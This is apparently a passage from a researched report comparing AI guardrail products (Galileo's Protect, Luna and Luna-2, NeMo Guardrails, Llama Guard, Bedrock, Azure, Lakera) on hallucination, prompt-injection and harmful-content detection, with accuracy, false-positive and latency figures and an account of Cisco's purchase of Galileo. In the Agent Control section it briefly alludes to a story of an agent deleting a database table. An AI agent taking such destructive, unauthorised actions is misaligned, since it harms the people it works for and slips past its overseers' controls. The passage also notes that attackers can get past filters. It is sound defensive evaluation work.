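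False positives do less harm when the application has another answer to offer. Niu and colleagues took pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and used the fine-tuned Llama 2 to pick one with no detected hallucination. The hallucination rate fell from 9.8% to 4.8%, and only 2 of the 450 cases had no such answer. With two weaker models, the rate fell from 52.4% to 19.3%, but 122 cases had no such answer. Protect's override, by contrast, replaces the answer with a message the company wrote in advance.

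### Luna-2 and Splunk

In 2025 Galileo brought out Luna-2, which works differently. It comes in two sizes, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and uses ordinary small language models such as Llama. Goel, Dsouza and colleagues (2026), in *Luna-2*, explain that the prompt asks a question, such as whether the documents fully support the answer, and the model may reply only "true" or "false". The software turns the model's raw scores for the two words, s(true) and s(false), into a probability:

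P(true) = e^s(true) / (e^s(true) + e^s(false))

For instance, raw scores of 2 and 0 give 0.88. An LLM judge usually writes out its reasoning first, and the detectors save most of the time by skipping that step. Each detector is a small add-on to a shared model, so one processor can run many of them.

In *Introducing Luna-2*, Bronsdon promised a delay of under 200 milliseconds with 10 to 20 detectors running at once. Goel and colleagues measured about 150 milliseconds for one check of about 1,250 tokens. At 15,000 tokens the delay rose to between 0.6 and 2 seconds, depending on the hardware and the model's size, so long documents could still use up Sanyal's latency budget. Galileo's documentation gives much lower figures for long inputs, such as 141 milliseconds for the smaller model on hardware for which Goel and colleagues reported 600 milliseconds.

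The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. A chart in Bronsdon's post gives 0.88. The documentation later gives an F1 of 0.95, just above GPT-4o's 0.94, but doesn't say which test produced these scores. Goel and colleagues also report 0.95 for detecting hallucinations on Galileo's own benchmark of about 4,400 supported answers and 600 unsupported ones.

That is much higher than Luna's 65.4%, but the two numbers probably measure different things. On RAGTruth, precision and recall describe how well a detector finds bad answers. Goel and colleagues don't say which kind of answer theirs refer to, but in their prompt "true" means supported. They also tried seven base models, and three had the same precision (0.87), recall (1.00) and F1 (0.93), which are almost exactly the scores a detector would get by calling every answer supported.

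If the figures do refer to supported answers, the main version of Luna-2, with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.96, would wrongly flag 4% of good answers and catch only about 47% of bad ones. Among the 10,000 answers above, it would block roughly 235 of the 500 hallucinations and 380 good answers. That is a far more usable guardrail than Luna, though more than half of the hallucinations would reach customers.

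Luna-2 also did well on other problems. Its F1 score was 0.94 for prompt injection on a public dataset and 0.89 for PII on a private one. GPT-4.1, polled three times for each verdict, scored 0.97 and 0.88.

After Cisco bought Galileo in 2026, Lin wrote that Splunk would use Luna-2 for evaluations and guardrails, and repeated the figure of under 200 milliseconds for its delay. By November, Splunk was offering models called Eval-G1. These look like Luna-2 or a close successor, since they also answer with a single token and use small add-ons to a shared model. Splunk's *Eval-G1 evaluation models* gives their delay as about a third of a second, while Hilts, in *Splunk Observability at Cisco Live*, gives about 100 milliseconds. According to Splunk's documentation, the default time limit for a guardrail is five minutes, so a company that wants quick replies needs to set its own.

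Hilts cites "95% benchmark accuracy" without naming the benchmark, and the product page gives an F1 of up to 0.95 for detectors that customers tune themselves. All these accuracy figures for Luna-2 and Eval-G1 come from Galileo or Splunk, not from independent tests.

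## How Galileo's claims compare with other guardrail products and open-source tools

Galileo claimed in a press release carried by AIwire that before Protect there was "no way to easily secure AI applications" from malicious inputs, or to protect users from hallucinated or unsafe replies. This was an exaggeration, because companies could already buy or download several tools that blocked malicious inputs and unsafe replies. Tools that blocked hallucinations were rarer, and Galileo offered one about two months before Amazon did.

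In his launch post, Chatterji made the narrower claim that most teams had no way in place to intercept messages, which can be true even when guardrail products exist.

### On the market before Protect

NVIDIA released NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit, on April 25, 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots* (2023). In NVIDIA's announcement, *Right on Track*, Cohen describes rules that keep a customer-service chatbot from discussing the weather, filter its language, or limit which outside programs it can connect to. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models*, a February 2024 survey, explains that the toolkit finds the sample conversations most like the current one and gives them to a language model, which chooses the chatbot's next step. The survey also covers Guardrails AI, an open-source library to which developers can add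 classifiers for problems such as toxicity.

Meta's Llama Guard is a language model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. According to *TRACE* (2026), the first version dates from 2023 and was trained on about 14,000 examples. To detect PII such as names and card numbers, companies could use Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft.

The cloud companies had products too. Microsoft introduced a prompt injection detector in November 2023 and an expanded version, Prompt Shields, in March 2024. Amazon made Bedrock Guardrails generally available in April 2024. Cloudflare introduced Firewall for AI a few weeks before Galileo launched Protect. SiliconANGLE described Cloudflare's product as a way to stop models from disclosing sensitive data in response to malicious prompts.

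| Tool | Available | What it covers | How it detects | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo Protect | April 2024 | Hallucination, toxicity, PII, prompt injection | Small models and rules | A service that the application calls |
| NeMo Guardrails | April 2023 | Off-topic and offensive replies, some hallucinations | Rules and calls to an LLM | The company's own application |
| Guardrails AI | By February 2024 | Depends on the checks a developer adds | Rules and optional classifiers | The company's own application |
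| Llama Guard | 2023 | Toxic and other harmful text | An LLM with 7 billion parameters, trained for the task | Wherever the company hosts the model |
| Bedrock Guardrails | April 2024 | Toxicity, PII, prompt injection, banned topics; hallucination from July 2024 | Filters and word lists | Amazon's cloud |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Injection detector from November 2023 | Toxicity, prompt injection; hallucination check announced March 2024 | Classifiers | Microsoft's cloud |
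| Lakera Guard | By August 2024 | Toxicity, PII, prompt injection | Proprietary detectors | Lakera's service or the company's servers |

Galileo's claim is easier to defend if the emphasis is on "easily". Until July 2024, Bedrock Guardrails worked only with models on Amazon's own platform. The open-source tools were free, but a company had to host them, connect them and often combine several to cover all four problems. Protect covered all four in one product, though it may have been in private beta at the time and so available only to some customers.

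### Hallucination checks

Two alternatives to Galileo's product existed in 2023. *NeMo Guardrails* (2023) includes a fact-checking rule for RAG applications. Vectara, which sells RAG software, released a hallucination detector called HHEM. It had more than 3.5 million downloads by 2025, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025).

Neither NeMo nor HHEM quite matched what Galileo was selling. NeMo usually has to wait for an LLM. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) measured 0.7 to 1 second per message for NeMo's checks on harmful content, several times what Luna needed for a typical reply. HHEM is only a detector, so a company had to write its own software to act on the scores.

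Microsoft announced groundedness detection on March 28, 2024, a month before Galileo's Protect. Microsoft's *Announcing new tools in Azure AI* describes it as a way to find "ungrounded material" in a model's output, but gives no accuracy figures. At the time, the reporter Paul Krill listed it among features "coming soon".

Amazon added hallucination detection to its Bedrock guardrails in July 2024. AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations and safeguard apps* (2024) explains that the tool gives each reply two scores, one for whether the source text supports it and one for whether it answers the question. The customer sets a minimum for each score.

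AWS demonstrated its guardrail with a bank's list of fees and minimum scores of 0.85 for support and 0.5 for relevance. When a user asked about transaction charges on a credit card, which the list doesn't mention, the model gave an unsupported answer and the guardrail blocked it. When the user asked about transaction charges on a checking account, the model answered with the monthly fee. The list supported that answer, but the answer didn't address the question, so the guardrail blocked it too. A check for support alone, like Luna's, would presumably have let the second answer through.

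AWS claimed that the guardrail "filters over 75% hallucinated responses". This is a recall figure, and Luna's recall on RAGTruth was higher, at 86%. But recall means little without the share of good answers that a guardrail also blocks, because a guardrail that blocked every reply would reach 100%.

According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the Classic tier of the service does not support conversational uses, so a support chatbot needs the Standard tier.

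#### Open detectors

*Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) compares HHEM with a newer open detector, Patronus AI's Lynx. HHEM gives the probability that a reply is consistent with its source. If the source is "I am in the United States" and the reply is "I am in California", the score is 0.3, because the source doesn't specify the state. Lynx, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 or 70 billion parameters, writes out its reasoning and then gives a pass or a fail. The written reasoning makes the verdict easier to check, but producing it is slow, and Galileo removed that step from Luna-2.

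Sardana compared HHEM and Lynx, but not Luna, with other detectors on six sets of questions and answers from finance, medicine and other fields. Neither was among the best on any set, though Sardana left Lynx out of the four sets that had been part of its training data. Simply asking GPT-4o-mini to grade the answer came first or second on three of the six. A tool from Cleanlab, a vendor that also hosts the study's code, performed most consistently.

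Luna does appear in *ORION Grounded in Context* (2025), a paper from another vendor, Deepchecks, though with scores copied from earlier work rather than from a new test. Deepchecks called Luna the state of the art "until recently". That was generous, since the fine-tuned Llama 2 had already done better on RAGTruth. *SIRIN* (2026) adds results for newer models on the same dataset. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for question answering:

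| Detector | Type | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | Small encoder | 51.3 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | Small encoder | 51.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General LLM, prompted | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Small LLM, fine-tuned | 71.4 |
| RAG-HAT | Larger LLM, trained on RAGTruth | 74.8 |

The comparison is a little unfair to Luna, which wasn't trained on RAGTruth. But Deepchecks reported an overall F1 of 83% for a detector that wasn't trained on it either, compared with 65% for Luna. Small LLMs seem to detect hallucinations better than small encoders, which is consistent with Galileo's switch to small LLMs for Luna-2.

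RAG-HAT had a precision of 76.5% and a recall of 73.1% on these questions. Under the assumptions used earlier to estimate Luna's false-positive rate at 28.5%, RAG-HAT's would be about 5%. Among 10,000 answers with 500 hallucinations, RAG-HAT would catch about 365 hallucinations and block about 460 good answers. Luna would catch about 35 more hallucinations but block almost six times as many good answers.

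Results also depend heavily on the test. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares five detectors on four datasets. On HaluEval, a set of deliberately written hallucinations, every detector had an F1 above 0.8, and one reached 0.996. On answers containing mistakes that RAG systems had made on their own, all five scored below 0.7. F1 was also 0.09 to 0.23 lower when the source text exceeded 5,000 characters than when it was short. A vendor's score of 0.95 on its own benchmark, like Galileo's for Luna-2, is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector would work on a customer's documents.

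### The case each vendor made

When Cerebral Valley asked Chatterji in mid-2024 what Galileo did differently, he said the company had started from research on evaluation. It had worked on measuring language models since 2021, its first hire was a researcher who built metrics, and it published its methods. He also said its products covered development and live use in one system. Observe could find hallucinations in live traffic, and Evaluate could then use those cases to test and improve the application.

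Chatterji compared Galileo with monitoring companies, prompt-testing tools and firms that had moved from tabular data. He didn't mention NVIDIA, Amazon or Microsoft, although they competed in guardrails. That may be because he was asked about evaluation and monitoring.

The claim about research is fairly well supported. Galileo published Luna's precision and recall on a public dataset, including the unfavorable results. The launch announcements for NeMo Guardrails and Microsoft's tools include no such figures, and Amazon's includes only percentages, without a false-positive rate. NVIDIA could also cite several years of research, but Galileo gave buyers more evidence they could check.

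Galileo was less unusual in covering both development and live use. In March 2024, Microsoft announced blocking, monitoring and pre-launch testing for a single platform, although some of these features were still in preview or not yet available.

Rivals justified guardrails in different ways. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing AI at Google Cloud Next with AI Runtime Protection* focuses on security threats, including prompt injection, malicious links and data theft. Amazon stressed company policy and compliance, citing MAPFRE, a Spanish insurer that used Bedrock Guardrails to apply its security rules consistently and anonymize personal data. NVIDIA stressed developers' control over what an application may discuss and connect to.

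NVIDIA also came closest to calling guardrails a condition of deployment. Jonathan Cohen, its vice president of applied research, said in April 2023 that safety tools were "critical to deploying models for enterprise use cases", according to Fudzilla's *Nvidia wants to make AI safer* (2023). A year later, Chatterji made the weaker claim that interception was "the next step".

Microsoft wrote that many organizations lacked the resources to stress-test their applications and so couldn't move confidently from prototype to production. Chatterji and his co-founders made a similar argument later that year, when they blamed poor measurement for the many trial projects that had been abandoned.

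His complaint about crude, improvised checks was also common. Three weeks after Protect came out, Nightfall AI launched a rival product also called Firewall for AI. Its chief technology officer, Rohan Sathe, said traditional tools fell short because they relied on "simplistic regexes", or text-matching patterns, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

### Independent tests

Outside researchers have tested many guardrails, but mostly on attacks and harmful content rather than hallucinations. Palit and Woods (2025), in *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, searched for products in August 2024 and found 13, but could test only seven because several vendors would not take part. Protect wasn't among the 13, although it had been out for three months.

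Their test set had 379 malicious prompts and 121 harmless ones. Some results:

| Tool | Malicious prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 50.1% | 5.7% | 0.07 |
| Azure Prompt Shields | 36.4% | 6.6% | 0.35 |
| LLM Guard (open source) | 60.4% | 12.3% | 1.59 |
| Rebuff (open source) | 84.0% | 68.0% | 29.33 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 93.9% | 43.8% | 0.35 |

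Lakera Guard was fast and raised few false alarms, but it missed half the attacks. When Palit and Woods also gave it the application's standing instructions, it caught 71% of the attacks and flagged 14% of the harmless prompts.

Three-quarters of these prompts were malicious, a far higher share than a normal chatbot would see. If 100 of 10,000 messages were attacks, then at the rates in the table Lakera Guard would catch 50 of them and block about 564 harmless messages, so only 8% of the blocked messages would be attacks. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Palit and Woods wrote some of the harmless prompts to resemble attacks. On an older public dataset, Lakera Guard caught 71% of attacks and flagged only 0.7% of harmless prompts, and at those rates half of the blocked messages would be attacks. But the vendors may have trained their tools on that dataset, so the real figure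 could well be between the two.

Kumar and colleagues found a similar trade-off between Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure guardrails. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells a guardrail that did well in their tests, but their results for the other products are still informative. Azure had an F1 score of 1.0 on several sets of harmless prompts but only 0.01 on one set of harmful requests, so it evidently blocked very little. Bedrock scored 0.92 on the harmful requests but 0.11 on a set of harmless prompts. If every prompt in that set was harmless, Bedrock let only about 6% of them through. These results don't include Galileo either.

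*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, was not produced by a vendor. It tested 33 systems from 17 developers for detection, false positives, delay and cost. The best specialized detectors and the best general LLMs caught 93 to 96% of harmful content, with similarly low false-positive rates. The specialized detectors were typically about five times faster, which supports Galileo's preference for small models. General LLMs usually did better on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, but they were slower, and the closed models cost 10 to 100 times as much. Two specialized detectors performed best on prompt injection.

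Waibl and colleagues didn't test hallucination detection. Guardrails AI publishes an index that tests it in 24 systems, but Waibl and colleagues point out that the company's own products top most of the categories.

Llama Guard's test results depend heavily on the cutoff for flagging text. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.8% of harmless items and missed 34.5% of harmful ones. General LLMs flagged an average of 32.9% of harmless items and missed 18.2% of harmful ones. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports results for finance, medicine and law, with the cutoff set so that the detector flags 1% of harmless text. At that setting, Llama Guard 3 caught 48% of harmful prompts about finance but only 21% of those about medicine, so a bank and a hospital would get very different protection from it. Determined attackers can also get past filters of this kind.

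### Agent Control and the sale to Cisco

Galileo launched Agent Control on March 11, 2026. In the announcement, Sheth argued that existing guardrails were in the wrong place. Filters around an agent check only its inputs and outputs. Guardrails inside an agent's code can check each step, but a company with fifty agents might have to edit all fifty to update one rule.

With Agent Control, a developer adds a one-line marker to each function that needs checking, such as the one that sends commands to a database. When the agent calls a marked function, the software checks the input or output against rules the company keeps in one place. It can then allow the step, log it, warn about it, steer the agent elsewhere or refuse. A refusal stops the function before it acts, which improves on Protect, which only returned an instruction the application could ignore. But the developer still has to mark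 the right functions, and an unmarked one would leave the same kind of gap as in Sheth's story of the deleted database table.

In 2024 Galileo sold Protect on the quality of its own detectors. It later began offering a way to manage other companies' detectors as well, and a single rule set can now combine Galileo's Luna with detectors from NVIDIA and Amazon.

Cisco, a launch partner, contributed guardrails from its security product AI Defense. Four weeks later, on April 9, it announced that it was buying Galileo for an undisclosed price. Galileo had raised $68.1 million, and its customers included Comcast and HP, according to CRN's *Cisco To Snap Up AI Observability Startup Galileo Technologies*.

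Cisco has completed its purchase of Galileo, and Splunk now sells the technology as Splunk Agent Observability. Cisco had said that companies needed to monitor hallucinations, bias, security problems and cost as well as delays and errors. It put Galileo with its monitoring products rather than with AI Defense. In *Cisco brings Splunk AI on premises, expands agent observability, monitors token costs*, Dubie (2026) reports that the product still includes guardrails as one feature among several, and that the main addition in September 2026 was a tool for tracking what agents spend on tokens.

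Galileo's sale to Cisco left existing customers with practical questions. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, thought monitoring tools needed the upgrade but said Cisco would soon have to explain its plans and prices, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco buys Galileo to strengthen Splunk's agentic monitoring capabilities* (2026).

Other guardrail companies were also being acquired. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, which makes LLM Guard and Rebuff, F5 bought CalypsoAI, and Check Point announced a deal to buy Lakera. Sheth had cited such purchases as a reason to make Agent Control open source, since they left companies with fewer independent options. Its Apache 2.0 license lets anyone keep using and changing the code, whatever Cisco decides to do with it.
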